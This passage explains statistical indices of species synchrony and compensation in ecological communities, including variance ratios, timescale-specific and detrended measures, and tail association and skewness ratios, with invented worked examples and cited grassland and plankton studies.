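| C | A + B | +0.73 | 1/6 |

The mean of the three correlations is −0.13, so η is close to zero.

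η ranges from −1 to +1 for any number of species. If the total is constant, each species falls by as much as the others together rise, so its correlation with their sum is −1 and η is −1. If all species are perfectly synchronous, these correlations are all +1, and so is η. With two species, η is their correlation.

Since η is a plain average, a rare species counts as much as a common one. Blüthgen and colleagues, who monitored 2,671 species of plants, arthropods, birds and bats at 300 sites in Germany, instead weighted each species' correlation by its share of total abundance, reasoning that the synchrony of common species has more influence on community stability. In the invented data, the weighted value is −0.29 because C, the only species that rises with the rest, makes up just a sixth of the total.

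Weighting can even change the sign of η. In the earlier example, where two common bird species compensate for each other and eighteen rare ones move in perfect step, VR is 0.22. The unweighted η is +0.15, since the rare species outnumber the common ones nine to one, but weighting by abundance makes it −0.70. Both values are correct, because a species chosen at random has a slight tendency to rise with the rest of the community, while most individual birds belong to species that fall when the rest rise.

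### Three indices for one community

The invented community looks clearly compensatory under VR, although five years are too few to rule out chance. It is strongly stabilised under φ, and its species are close to uncorrelated under η. These results differ because the indices use different baselines and weight the species differently.

A VR of 0.54 means that the total has 54% of the variance it would have without covariances. VR is the index to use to find out whether species compensate, in the narrow sense of negative covariance, strongly enough to affect the total.

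φ compares the variance of the total with its value under perfect synchrony, so it includes the full effect of statistical averaging. It is the right index for measuring how much of the species' variability remains in the total, but a low value alone is not evidence of compensation. The earlier example of twenty species with an average correlation of +0.1 has a φ of 0.145, lower than the invented community's 0.195, even though the twenty species' covariances are positive on balance.

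η describes how a typical species moves in relation to the rest, regardless of how much it fluctuates. It is near zero here because C, which has the smallest variance, offsets most of the negative correlations of A and B. The correlation for A is weak because B and C largely cancel each other out, and the small fluctuations that remain in their sum have little to do with A. VR and φ are less affected by C, since it contributes only a seventh of the summed variances. Picó and colleagues describe φ as a measure of "stabilization" and η as a measure of "correlation".

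The indices also respond differently when species are added. If all species have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then

η = ρ√(n − 1) / √(1 + (n − 2)ρ).

The following values are for a correlation of 0.1 between all pairs.

| Number of species | VR | φ | φ if independent | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.145 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
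| 50 | 5.9 | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

As species are added, φ falls while VR and η rise, even though the relationship between any two species stays the same. So η does not fully remove the effect of species number. It stays at zero for independent species, but a weak positive correlation between pairs produces a higher η in a larger community. When many species are summed, their individual fluctuations partly cancel, so the sum follows their shared fluctuations more closely than any one species does. Each species is therefore more strongly correlated with the sum of the others than with a typical one of them.

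The choice of index matters more in some studies than in others. *Asynchrony among local communities stabilises ecosystem function of metacommunities* reports very similar results when the Gross index replaces φ in its analyses involving species richness. Blüthgen and colleagues reached the same conclusions with weighted and unweighted η. Correlations between unweighted η and φ were at least 0.68 in their data, but a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in one index unexplained by the other. In Picó and colleagues' vertebrate survey, the estimated effect of species number on synchrony changed sign when they replaced φ with η. An analysis across communities with different numbers of species should therefore report more than one index, or at least show φ next to its value for independent species.

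### Dividing stability into separate effects

A more recent approach is to divide the variability of a total into several factors instead of choosing a single index. Segrestin, Götzenberger and colleagues (2024), in *A unified framework for partitioning the drivers of stability of ecological communities*, separate the effects of dominant species, asynchrony and diversity within a single community. Earlier conclusions about these effects had depended on indirect tests and comparisons between communities. Their equation is

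CV of the total = CVₑ × Δ × ψ × ω.

CVₑ is the expected CV of a species of average abundance, estimated from how variance rises with mean abundance across the community. The dominance effect, Δ, is the weighted mean CV divided by CVₑ. It is below 1 if the abundant species are relatively steady and above 1 if they are relatively variable. Multiplying CVₑ by Δ gives the weighted mean CV, so the other two factors, the asynchrony effect ψ and the averaging effect ω, must multiply to √φ.

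To separate ψ from ω, Segrestin and colleagues rescale √φ so that independent species have the same value in every community. In the software for the method, the function *Partitioning of the temporal CV of ecological communities* calculates

ψ = (√φ)^β, where β = log(1/2) / log(φ if independent).

If the species are independent, ψ is √(1/2), or 0.71, whatever their number and variances. This is also the value of √φ for two independent species with equal variances. Lower values of ψ indicate compensation and higher values indicate synchrony. The averaging effect is ω = √φ/ψ. For A, B and C, β is 0.68, which gives a ψ of 0.58 and an ω of 0.77. Since 0.58 is below 0.71, the community is compensatory on this scale too.

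This partition and the one by Zhao and colleagues can rank the same causes differently. In the invented community, √φ is 0.44. Zhao and colleagues' method splits this into factors of 0.60 for averaging and 0.74 for compensation, so averaging has the larger effect. In the partition by Segrestin and colleagues, asynchrony has the larger effect, with a factor of 0.58 against 0.77 for averaging. The rankings differ because independence alone gives a ψ of 0.71. The asynchrony effect therefore includes as much averaging as two equal, independent species would provide, and only averaging beyond that counts towards ω. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the compensatory factor for independent species is 1, and all the averaging is in the other factor.

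The two-species baseline is also a problem when one species accounts for most of the variability. With standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, φ for independent species is 0.71, higher than the 0.5 for two equal species. The averaging effect is then above 1 unless the species are perfectly synchronous, as if diversity made the total less stable. According to the software manual, Segrestin (2024), *Partitioning the Drivers of Stability of Ecological Communities*, the software does not calculate the effects' relative contributions if any effect exceeds 1.

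Gresse, Segrestin and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities*, applied the partition to 40 communities of annual plants in Israel, using 13 years of data from four climates ranging from desert to moist Mediterranean. They found that asynchrony stabilised the communities in all four climates, independently of the number of species, while averaging was weaker in the driest and wettest climates. Asynchrony would also appear to stabilise independent species, with a ψ of 0.71 that lowers the CV of the total by 29%, so this result alone does not show that the plants compensated for one another. Evidence of compensation would require ψ to be reliably below 0.71, not just below 1.

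## Separating short-term from long-term synchrony

A single variance ratio (VR) combines fluctuations on every timescale, from one bad summer to a decades-long change. This can mislead when species share good and bad years but their long-term trends diverge. The invented counts below are for two such species, D and E.

| Year | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 21 | 34 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
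| 3 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 21 | 13 | 34 |

Each year, D and E either both increase or both decrease, but over the whole period D gains 8 animals and E loses 8. Their covariance is −6.5 and their VR is 14/27, or 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 of the three-species community, in which B fell whenever A rose.

### Removing the trend

Lepš, Götzenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for long-term directional trends on year-to-year synchrony in species fluctuations*, warn that long-term trends can distort measures of year-to-year synchrony in either direction. Species with opposite trends look more compensatory than they are from year to year. Species that all increase, as many plants do after a fire, look synchronous even if a good year for one is a bad year for another.

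One of their two remedies is to fit a trend to each species, subtract it from the counts, and calculate synchrony from the residuals. The best-fitting straight line rises by 2 a year for D and falls by 2 a year for E. Both species have the same residuals: +1, −2, +2, −2 and +1. Their VR is therefore 2, the highest possible value for two species.

If the trends are straight lines, their effect on VR can be calculated exactly. Residuals from a least-squares line are uncorrelated with time, so they are also uncorrelated with the straight-line trend of any other species. The covariance of two species is therefore the covariance of their trends plus the covariance of their residuals, and

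VR − 1 = 2 × (sum of the trend covariances + sum of the residual covariances) / (sum of the species' variances).

For D and E, the trend covariance is −10 and the residual covariance is +3.5. The trends therefore contribute −20/27 (−0.74) and the residuals contribute +7/27 (+0.26). These sum to −0.48, which equals the ordinary VR of 0.52 minus 1.

Real species seldom change in a straight line. If a grass colonises a plot halfway through a study and then levels off, a straight line fits it badly and leaves slow swings in the residuals. The other remedy, a moving window of three years, does not require the ecologist to choose a shape for the trend. Valencia, de Bello and colleagues (2020), in *Directional trends in species composition over time*, give the formula. For a species with counts x over n years, the three-term variance is

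T3 = sum of (x(i) − 2x(i + 1) + x(i + 2))² / (6(n − 2)).

The expression in brackets is zero if the three counts lie on a straight line, so a steady trend contributes nothing. The formula divides by 6 because, if successive counts are independent, the expression has 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times the variance of a single count. For D, the expression is 7, −8 and 7 in the three possible windows, so T3 is 162/18, or 9. T3 is also 9 for E, and it is 36 for the total. Using these values in place of ordinary variances gives a VR of 36/(9 + 9), or 2, the same as for the residuals.

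The window also removes most of the variation from slow cycles, along with trends. A regular ten-year cycle is nearly straight over any three years, so only 2.4% of its variance remains in T3. A four-year cycle keeps 67% of its variance, while the variance of a two-year alternation is inflated to 267% of its original value. An index based on T3 therefore describes synchrony from one year to the next and largely misses slow cycles in which species may repeatedly compensate for each other.

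Valencia and colleagues applied the window to 77 plant datasets from around the world, with almost 7,800 plots sampled at least six times. Measured with the abundance-weighted version of the Gross index (η), synchrony increased significantly in about 30 datasets when the window was applied and decreased significantly in about 10. The ranking of the datasets changed little, with a correlation of 0.81 between the ranks before and after. In 38 datasets, some plots kept their previous conditions while others received a new treatment, such as fertiliser or the exclusion of grazing animals. The window changed synchrony significantly in the treated plots of 21 of these datasets, but in the untreated plots of only 10. This fits the idea that trends are responsible, since a new treatment favours some species over others for years.

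Valencia and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overemphasised compensation. That follows if compensation means opposite changes from year to year. But they count both slow cycles and steady change as trends, so their results may partly reflect repeated compensation over longer timescales.

Whether to remove trends depends on the question. A farmer who wants a pasture's growth to stay steady over thirty years benefits when one grass replaces another, and removing trends would hide this replacement. An ecologist studying how species respond to each year's weather would do better to remove them. Zhao and colleagues left trends in when they split VR by timescale, because ecologists have traditionally calculated VR from the original data.

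### Variance and covariance at each timescale

Spectral methods divide a record into many timescales instead of only a trend and a remainder. Like phase randomisation, they break each series into regular waves. In a 28-year record, the waves have periods of 28, 14, 9.3 and 7 years, and so on down to 2 years.

A power spectrum shows how much each wave contributes to a species' variance. A wave of amplitude a contributes a²/2 if its period is longer than two years. Waves of different periods are uncorrelated over the whole record, so their contributions add up to the species' variance.

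A cospectrum does the same for the covariance of two species. If their waves at some period have amplitudes a and b, the contribution is

ab/2 × cos(phase difference).

The cosine is 1 if the two waves peak together, 0 if one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle, and −1 if one peaks when the other is at its lowest. Two species on a ten-year cycle whose peaks are two and a half years apart therefore have no covariance, even if one follows the other exactly.

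Zhao and colleagues define a VR for every period by replacing variances with spectra and covariances with cospectra:

VR at a given period = (sum of the species' spectra + 2 × sum of the cospectra of all pairs) / (sum of the species' spectra).

The numerator is the power spectrum of the community total. The VR at a given period means the same as the ordinary VR, but only for fluctuations with that period.

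These values do not add up to the ordinary VR, but a weighted average of them does. The weight of a period is its share of the species' variance:

weight = (sum of the species' spectra at that period) / (sum of the species' variances).

Multiplying the VR at a period by its weight cancels the summed spectra and leaves the part of the total's variance that comes from that period, divided by the sum of the species' variances. Adding these ratios over all periods gives the ordinary VR, which is the variance of the total divided by the sum of the species' variances.

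The Loreau–de Mazancourt index (φ) has no timescale-specific version of this kind, because its denominator adds up species' standard deviations, which don't add across timescales. If two waves contribute variances of 9 and 16 to a species, their standard deviations are 3 and 4, but the species' standard deviation is 5, not 7. Zhao and colleagues tried to extend φ to separate timescales and judged the result unsatisfactory for use on data.

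### Two timescales hidden in one number

The ordinary VR averages over timescales, so it can conceal synchrony on one of them. Zhao and colleagues showed this with an artificial community of five species, in which each species' time series is the sum of two waves. The three-year wave has an amplitude of 0.2 and is the same in all species, so they are perfectly synchronous on that timescale. The ten-year wave has an amplitude of 0.6 and starts at a random point in each species. The community's ordinary VR is 1.06, which suggests that the species are independent.

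We can calculate this number from the amplitudes. The three-year wave has a variance of 0.2²/2, or 0.02, and the ten-year wave has a variance of 0.18, so the three-year wave accounts for 10% of each species' variance. Five perfectly synchronous species with equal variances have a VR of 5. For the average to be 1.06, VR at ten years must be about 0.63.

| Period | Share of species' variance | VR | Share × VR |
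|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| All | 100% | | 1.06 |

The three-year waves are a third as high as the ten-year waves but contribute nearly as much to the variability of the total, because they reinforce each other while the ten-year waves largely cancel.

Zhao and colleagues describe the species as compensatory at the ten-year timescale because the variance ratio (VR) is below 1. But the phases were random, and five waves with random phases would produce a VR below 0.63 almost half the time. The value describes what happened in this simulation, but it would be poor evidence that anything made the species alternate.

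Smoothing the data with a moving average of the desired length and then calculating an ordinary VR does not isolate synchrony at that timescale. Zhao and colleagues explain that averaging removes fast fluctuations but keeps all the slow ones. If an ecologist samples at some interval, or averages over it, VR covers every timescale from twice that interval upwards. A VR calculated from five-year averages, for example, combines synchrony at all timescales from ten years to the length of the record.

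In the artificial community, the mistake would reverse the conclusion. A three-year moving average cancels a three-year wave because each window contains exactly one cycle. VR would then be about 0.63, and an analyst who took this as the result for three years would report compensation where synchrony is perfect. The three-year window of Lepš and colleagues suppresses slow waves instead. It would give a VR of about 4.4, close to the true value for three years, but would reveal almost nothing about the ten-year wave.

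### Short and long timescales in six grasslands

The square metre of grassland at Jasper Ridge has an ordinary variance ratio (VR) of 0.457. Zhao and colleagues separated the fluctuations in its 28-year record into those with periods shorter than four years and those with periods of four years or longer. The results are in the tsvr documentation on R-universe.

| Timescale | Share of species' variance | VR | Share × VR |
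|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 years | 17% | 1.37 | 0.24 |
| 4 years or more | 83% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| All | 100% | | 0.46 |

The plants were synchronous on short timescales and strongly compensatory on long ones. Short timescales account for only 17% of the species' variance but slightly more than half of the variance of total cover. A manager concerned about sudden drops in plant cover would learn little from the overall VR, which suggests that the species mainly offset one another.

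To test whether chance could explain the difference between the two bands, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the years 1,000 times, keeping each year's species values together. This leaves the ordinary VR unchanged but removes any systematic difference between timescales. None or almost none of the shuffled records had a difference as large as the real one. Because the test only compares the bands with each other, it does not show whether independent species could produce a short-term VR of 1.37 by chance.

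The four-year boundary has a mathematical basis. Successive years tend to be alike in a wave with a period longer than four years, and on opposite sides of the mean in a faster wave. Four years is also twice the shortest period that annual data can show. Neither reason depends on the lifespan of the plants or the timing of droughts, so other boundaries may suit other communities better.

This plot is a more striking example than the grasslands as a whole. Zhao and colleagues analysed 150 plots at six sites in the United States, most of which had a VR below 1. Average VR differed between short and long timescales at only two sites, Jasper Ridge and the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan. At these two sites, the plants tended to compensate on both timescales, but more strongly on the long one. No site as a whole showed clear compensation on one timescale and clear synchrony on the other.

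At the other four sites, the averages for short and long timescales were similar. Every site had individual plots that were compensatory at short timescales and synchronous at long ones, or the reverse. Some of these switches will have been due to chance, because records of a few decades give noisy estimates. Jasper Ridge and Jornada, a desert site in New Mexico, were the only sites where significantly more plots differed between timescales than the test's false-positive rate would explain.

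Splitting the variability of the total in the same way helps explain differences between sites. At all six sites, species varied more on long timescales than on short ones. At Kellogg, stronger long-term compensation offset this difference, so the total varied about equally on both timescales. At Jasper Ridge, the species' long-term fluctuations were so much larger than their short-term ones that compensation reduced the difference in the total but did not eliminate it.

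### Plankton in lakes and ponds

Plankton ecologists began to separate timescales earlier, because they often have many samples per year. Vasseur and Gaedke (2007) compared the power spectrum of a whole community with the average spectrum of its members. If the members fluctuate strongly at some period but the total does not, the members must be cancelling each other out. Gonzalez and Loreau explain that the ratio of the two spectra, each scaled as explained variance, is 1 at a period where the populations are perfectly correlated and 0 where they compensate perfectly.

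Vasseur and Gaedke applied this ratio to plankton from Lake Constance. They found compensation among both algae and crustaceans on timescales shorter than a year, and synchrony on other timescales. An ordinary VR would have averaged the two together. The seasons in a temperate lake affect most species, so a strong shared annual cycle can easily mask faster compensation.

An earlier analysis of the same lake, *A seasonal alternation of coherent and compensatory dynamics occurs in phytoplankton* (2005), found that edible and less edible algae compensated in summer and autumn, when animals were grazing on them and nutrients were scarce. A likely reason is that grazers remove the edible algae and leave more nutrients for the less edible ones.

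A Fourier spectrum cannot show such seasonal changes, because each of its waves runs through the entire record at a constant height. Wavelets are short waves that fade out at both ends. The analyst slides a wavelet along the record to see when a fluctuation occurs, and stretches or compresses the wavelet to look for slower or faster fluctuations. This gives a separate estimate for every date and timescale.

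Keitt and Fischer (2006) and Keitt (2008) used wavelets to reanalyse the zooplankton of Little Rock Lake, where the ordinary VR had shown neither compensation nor synchrony in the community as a whole. At each date and timescale, their modulus ratio divides the size of fluctuations in the community total by the combined size of the species' fluctuations. It approaches 0 when species compensate and 1 when they move together.

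According to Gonzalez and Loreau, plant-eating cladocerans shifted to strongly negative correlations on timescales of four to seven years as the lake became more acidic. In the reference basin, the zooplankton compensated on a timescale of about two years. The acidified basin nearly lost the acid-sensitive copepods that had dominated in winter. Without them, seasonal variation in the total increased and the community appeared synchronous on the annual timescale. The effect of acidification on synchrony therefore depended on the timescale, which a single VR for the whole record could not show.

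These lake studies do not show whether a fluctuating environment itself causes compensation. In *Environmental Fluctuations Induce Scale-Dependent Compensation and Increase Stability in Plankton Ecosystems*, Downing, Brown and colleagues (2008) tested this in experimental ponds. Some ponds received nutrients in recurring pulses, and others had a constant environment. They combined VR with wavelets to measure synchrony among the zooplankton.

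In a pond experiment by Downing and colleagues, zooplankton were asynchronous only on long timescales (periods of about 80 days) and only in ponds with recurring disturbances. On timescales of about 10 days, and in constant environments, they were mostly synchronous. Reduced synchrony made total zooplankton and the ponds' productivity steadier. The researchers conclude that environmental fluctuations can stabilise a community in the long run despite disturbing it in the short run. Because they controlled the disturbances, their experiment is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation in a lake survey, although the zooplankton of small ponds may respond differently from longer-lived organisms.

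Plankton ecologists have since applied wavelets to zooplankton from 58 lakes, but the method needs longer records than most grassland studies have. Zhao and colleagues designed their variance ratio for shorter records. Unlike the earlier methods, it divides the ordinary variance ratio exactly into contributions from each timescale.

### Why timescales differ

The simplest explanation is that different parts of the environment change at different speeds. Shoemaker, Hallett and colleagues (2022), in *The long and the short of it*, tested this and three other explanations with a model of two competing species. The abundance of species i in the next time step is

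N_i(t + 1) = N_i(t) × exp[r_i(1 − N_i(t)/K_i − β N_j(t)/K_j) + environmental effects].

Here r is a species' growth rate when it is rare, K is the abundance it would settle at alone in a constant environment, and β is the strength of competition from the other species, j. The environmental effects came from one fast and one slow wave. They ran each simulation for 100 steps, discarded the first 50 and calculated VR on short and long timescales.

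When both species responded the same way to the fast wave but in opposite ways to the slow one, they were synchronous on short timescales and compensatory on long ones. The ordinary VR mostly reflected the slow compensation and largely hid the fast synchrony.

Differences in growth rate had a less obvious effect. Both species now responded to the environment in the same direction, but one grew so slowly (r = 0.15, compared with 1.00 for the other) that it was still recovering when conditions changed again. This delay alone produced compensation on every timescale. A species with a very high growth rate (r = 1.8) overshot its sustainable abundance and then oscillated, so it was synchronous with its competitor on short timescales but not on long ones.

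Movement between places can also mix short-term and long-term patterns of synchrony. In a model with two patches, species responded alike to a fast driver in one patch and in opposite ways to a slow driver in the other. Without movement, each patch showed only the pattern produced by its own driver. When 40% of individuals moved to the other patch at each step, both patterns appeared in both patches. An ecologist who sampled only one patch might then look for a local cause of a fluctuation that came from the other.

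In the final simulation, one species responded to the environment at all times and the other only when conditions such as temperature exceeded a threshold. The two species initially compensated on long timescales. When the average temperature increased, the second species crossed its threshold more often, and synchrony increased on all timescales. Past compensation may therefore not continue in a changing climate, even if the species and their competition stay the same. However, the model contains only two species, and the size of the effect depends on where the threshold lies.

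Shoemaker and colleagues tested the first two explanations at Jasper Ridge, where gophers regularly clear small patches of vegetation. They chose plots where the annual wildflowers *Plantago erecta* and *Microseris douglasii* had both been reasonably common before gophers disturbed the ground. In 85 such records, the two species were synchronous on short timescales and compensatory on long ones. Shoemaker and colleagues attribute the short-term synchrony to the gophers and the long-term compensation to climate, since *Plantago* does better in dry years and *Microseris* shows no clear response.

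*Plantago* and a perennial grass showed the same pattern in 41 records, which agrees with the simulation of different growth rates. Gophers harmed both plants, but the grass took longer to recover. Because the researchers selected plots that gophers had disturbed, a shared initial decline was almost guaranteed. The results show that the method can detect such a decline in real data, but they don't show how common short-term synchrony is in undisturbed grassland.

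In both the simulations and the field data, the ordinary VR was closer to the long-term result than to the short-term one. Shoemaker and colleagues call this a bias towards slow drivers, which becomes stronger with longer records and larger slow fluctuations. The bias arises because VR weights each timescale by its share of the species' variance. If successive years are independent, half of a species' variance in a long record comes from periods longer than four years. For the persistent species described earlier, whose deviation from the mean each year is on average 0.7 times the previous year's, the share is 89%.

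This weighting is correct for explaining the variance of the total over the whole record, but misleading for judging how species respond to each year's weather, because a large shared response can have little effect on the average. It also makes VRs from records of different lengths hard to compare, because longer records include slower fluctuations, which can change VR even if the species behave exactly as before.

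### How much a short record can show

Zhao and colleagues consider their method suitable for records with more than ten evenly spaced observations. An eleven-year record contains waves with periods of 11, 5.5, 3.7, 2.8 and 2.2 years. Only the first two fall in the long band, and the 11-year wave completes just one cycle. The method can calculate a VR for that band, but one or two unusual years could change it considerably. Annual data also cannot show fluctuations with periods shorter than two years, such as alternation between spring and autumn species.

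Gaps in the record are also a problem because Fourier methods need a value for every date. The tsvr documentation on R-universe mentions replacing missing values with the median of the species' other values. This is unlikely to create false synchrony, but it can hide real synchrony if many values are missing.

Even without gaps, spectra are very jagged. A longer record doesn't automatically solve this problem, because it adds more periods instead of making the estimate at each one more precise. Statisticians usually smooth a spectrum by averaging neighbouring periods. The tsvr package leaves it unsmoothed so that the parts add up exactly to the ordinary VR, and according to its documentation, individual peaks should not be given much weight. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare broad bands, which means they can't tell which periods within a band are responsible.

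Slow cycles and trends are the hardest to tell apart, and only a longer record can distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues note that a cycle lasting more than about twice the length of the record looks just like a trend. They also note that no population can increase or decrease at the same rate forever, so a trend in thirty years of data may be part of a cycle that takes a century.

The method counts trends mainly as long-term fluctuations. A straight-line trend over 28 years has 94% of its variance at periods of four years or longer, so opposite trends could in principle produce the low long-term VR at Jasper Ridge. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A straight-line trend has almost nine times as much variance in the 28-year wave as in the 9.3-year wave, while in the Jasper Ridge plot the 28-year wave accounts for only 18% of the species' variance and the 9.3-year wave for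 35%. The VR at 9.3 years is 0.10, so the strongest compensation appears to come from a cycle of roughly a decade, although 28 years of data contain only three such cycles.

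## Whether species are scarce together more often than common together

A boom and a crash of the same size add equally to a variance, because squaring a deviation removes its sign. The variance ratio (VR) therefore cannot distinguish species that crash together from species that boom together, and splitting it by timescale does not help. This distinction can matter more than the variance to a farmer whose cattle depend on a pasture's total growth.

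Two invented pairs of species, F with G and H with J, illustrate the problem. All four species have the same eight counts, in different orders.

| Year | F | G | F + G | H | J | H + J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
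| 7 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 8 | 12 | 7 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The two pairs have the same value on every measure described so far. In both, each species has a mean of 6 and a variance of 14.3, and the covariance is 10.6, which gives a correlation of 0.74 and a VR of 1.74. The Loreau–de Mazancourt index (φ) is 0.87. The Gross index (η) equals the correlation when there are only two species, so it is also 0.74.

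But F and G have their worst years together, and their total falls as low as 2. The total of H and J never falls below 5, because each does fairly well in the other's worst year. H and J peak together, and their total reaches 24, compared with 19 for F and G. A predator that needs at least five of these animals a year would go hungry in two years out of eight if it fed on F and G, but never if it fed on H and J.

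### Measuring the two tails separately

Statisticians call the lowest values of a variable the left tail of its distribution and the highest values the right tail. *A new approach to interspecific synchrony in population ecology using tail association* (Ghosh, Sheppard and colleagues, 2020) defines left-tail association as a positive relationship that is stronger among low values than among high ones, as with F and G. In right-tail association, the relationship is stronger among high values, as with H and J.

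One way to measure whether two species are scarce together more often than common together is to split their rank correlation into parts. Ranking replaces each species' lowest count with 1, its next lowest with 2, and so on. This removes all information about how each species' counts are distributed and leaves only how the two species are related. The idea comes from the theory of copulas, which describe that relationship mathematically and are widely used in finance but rarely in ecology.

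The ordinary Spearman correlation is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. In the example, the mean rank is 4.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 42 for each species. For F and G, the products of their rank deviations add up to 32, so the correlation is 32/42, or 0.76. The partial Spearman correlation counts only the products from some of the years. Years 1 to 4, in which the two ranks add up to less than 9, contribute 21/42, or 0.50. The other four years contribute 11/42, or 0.26. Subtracting the second part from the first gives +0.24, and a positive value indicates left-tail association. H and J also have a Spearman correlation of 0.76, but the two parts are reversed, so the difference is −0.24.

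Ghosh, Sheppard and colleagues applied this measure to four species of *Ceratium*, single-celled plankton that can contribute to harmful red tides. The data covered 15 areas of the seas around the United Kingdom from 1958 to 2013. Nearly all the significant relationships between species were positive. In most areas one tail clearly dominated. The species tended to be scarce together (left tail) in about half of these areas and abundant together (right tail) in the rest. Only the right-tail areas would be expected to have years of exceptionally high total *Ceratium*.

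Four species form only six pairs, and all six share the same few extreme years, so one unusual year can shift a whole area's result towards one tail. The differences between areas have a likely cause, which is evidence that they are real. Cold water in these seas tends to carry more nutrients, so *Ceratium* does better in cold years. If very cold water is no better for it than moderately cold water, its abundance levels off in cold years but still drops in warm ones. All the species are then scarce in the same warm years, while other factors determine which does best in cold years.

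As this explanation predicts, across the 15 areas, species with stronger left-tail association with their environment (sea temperature and the density of a grazing copepod) also had stronger left-tail association with each other. The correlation was significant. But both measures use the same plankton counts, so a chance pattern in the counts could affect both.

Levelling off in good conditions is one of several ways tail association can arise. Reuman, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Insights Into Spatial Synchrony Enabled by Long‐Term Data*, describe others for populations of one species in different places, and the reasoning also applies to different species in one place. Populations may respond little to mild stress but collapse under severe stress. For example, small storms do little damage to giant kelp in sheltered water, so local conditions decide how each stand fares, but a severe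 storm reduces all the stands at once. Extreme stress may also be more widely shared, as when the worst droughts cover the largest areas.

These definitions need modifying for species that compensate, because one is abundant when the other is scarce, so the left tail of one corresponds to the right tail of the other. Negative relationships can also be asymmetric. *Estimating synchronous and compensatory dynamics in community ecology*, a 2019 conference abstract, reports that the native wildflower *Plantago erecta* was rare whenever the invasive grass *Bromus hordeaceus* was abundant, but could be either common or rare when the grass was scarce. This suggests that the grass limits the wildflower rather than the other way round, which a correlation coefficient alone could not show.

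### The skewness ratio

Tail association describes pairs of species, but a community's stability depends on the total across all its species. *Species relationships in the extremes and their influence on community stability* (Ghosh, Cottingham and Reuman, 2021) therefore introduced the skewness ratio to complement VR.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of a deviation and gives large ones extra weight, so skewness is negative if a total has a few deep crashes and positive if it has a few high peaks. The total of F and G has a skewness of −0.35, and the total of H and J has a skewness of +0.47. (Both calculations divide by the number of years, 8.)

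The skewness ratio compares the total with the same baseline as VR, a community of independent species:

skewness ratio = (skewness of the total) / (skewness of the total if the species were independent).

The denominator follows from the same kind of algebra as the identity for the variance of a total. For two species with deviations a and b,

(a + b)³ = a³ + b³ + 3a²b + 3ab².

If the species are independent, the last two terms average zero in the long run. Only the species' own cubes remain, so

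skewness if independent = (sum of the species' average cubed deviations) / (sum of the species' variances)^(3/2).

With more than two species, there are also products of three different species' deviations, which average zero under independence too. In the example, each species has an average cubed deviation of 4.5 and a variance of 12.5, both again calculated by dividing by 8. These sum to 9 and 25 across the two species, so the denominator is 9/25^1.5, or 0.072. The skewness ratio is −4.8 for F and G and +6.5 for H and J.

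VR is the factor by which relationships between species change the variance of the total, compared with what it would be if the species were independent. The skewness ratio is the equivalent factor for skewness, so a value of 1 means that these relationships leave the skewness unchanged. A VR below 1 always means a steadier total, but the meaning of the skewness ratio depends on whether the total would be skewed left or right if the species were independent.

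| Skewness ratio | Independent total has high peaks (positive skewness) | Independent total has deep crashes (negative skewness) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Peaks become more pronounced | Crashes become more pronounced |
| Between 0 and 1 | Peaks become less pronounced | Crashes become less pronounced |
| Below 0 | The total leans towards crashes instead | The total leans towards peaks instead |

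Skewness is measured relative to the standard deviation, so it describes the shape of the fluctuations, not their size. A community whose crashes are milder relative to its variance can still have worse crashes than another community because its variance is larger. The skewness ratio therefore has to be read together with the variance ratio (VR).

Ghosh, Cottingham and Reuman applied the ratio to several decades of grassland records. The sites were Hays and Konza Prairie, both in Kansas, according to Ghosh's research summary, *Developing theory to understand synchrony and stability in extreme environments*. They found that relationships between species can soften booms in the community total while making crashes worse, or do the reverse. VR is a single measure of stability, so it cannot show that the same relationships stabilise a community in one respect and destabilise it in another. Results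 from two prairies in one state show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in grasslands generally.

The skewness ratio is also awkward because it reflects the overall strength of synchrony as well as tail association. Suppose four species with equal variances and equal skewness are perfectly synchronous. Their total is as skewed as each species. If they were independent, the total would be only half as skewed, because summing independent species makes the total more symmetrical. The skewness ratio is therefore 2, even though the species are related equally closely in both tails. To isolate the effect of tail association, an ecologist would have to compare the real community with artificial ones that have the same correlations but no difference between the tails. The 2019 abstract on *Plantago* and *Bromus* also reports a resampling analysis in which tail association between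 species influenced the skewness of total biomass.

The other difficulty is that the denominator can be close to zero. The counts of F, G, H and J are nearly symmetrical, so modest skewnesses of −0.35 and +0.47 produced ratios as extreme as −4.8 and +6.5. The same can happen in species-rich communities, even if each species is strongly skewed. If twenty independent species with equal variances each have a skewness of 1, the skewness of their total is only 0.22. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately shows whether a large ratio reflects a large effect or just a small denominator.

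### How much a few decades can reveal

A thirty-year record has only three years in its worst tenth, so one severe drought can determine the result, especially because skewness cubes each deviation. In the total of H and J, the cubed deviations add up to 1,080, but the best year alone contributes 1,728, so the sum would be negative without it.

Even if a total has no real skewness, its skewness in a sample will usually differ from zero by chance. If we draw 30 independent values from a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, their skewness has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Values like those of the two invented pairs could therefore easily arise by chance in a thirty-year record. Halving this uncertainty would take about 145 years of data, and longer for persistent populations.

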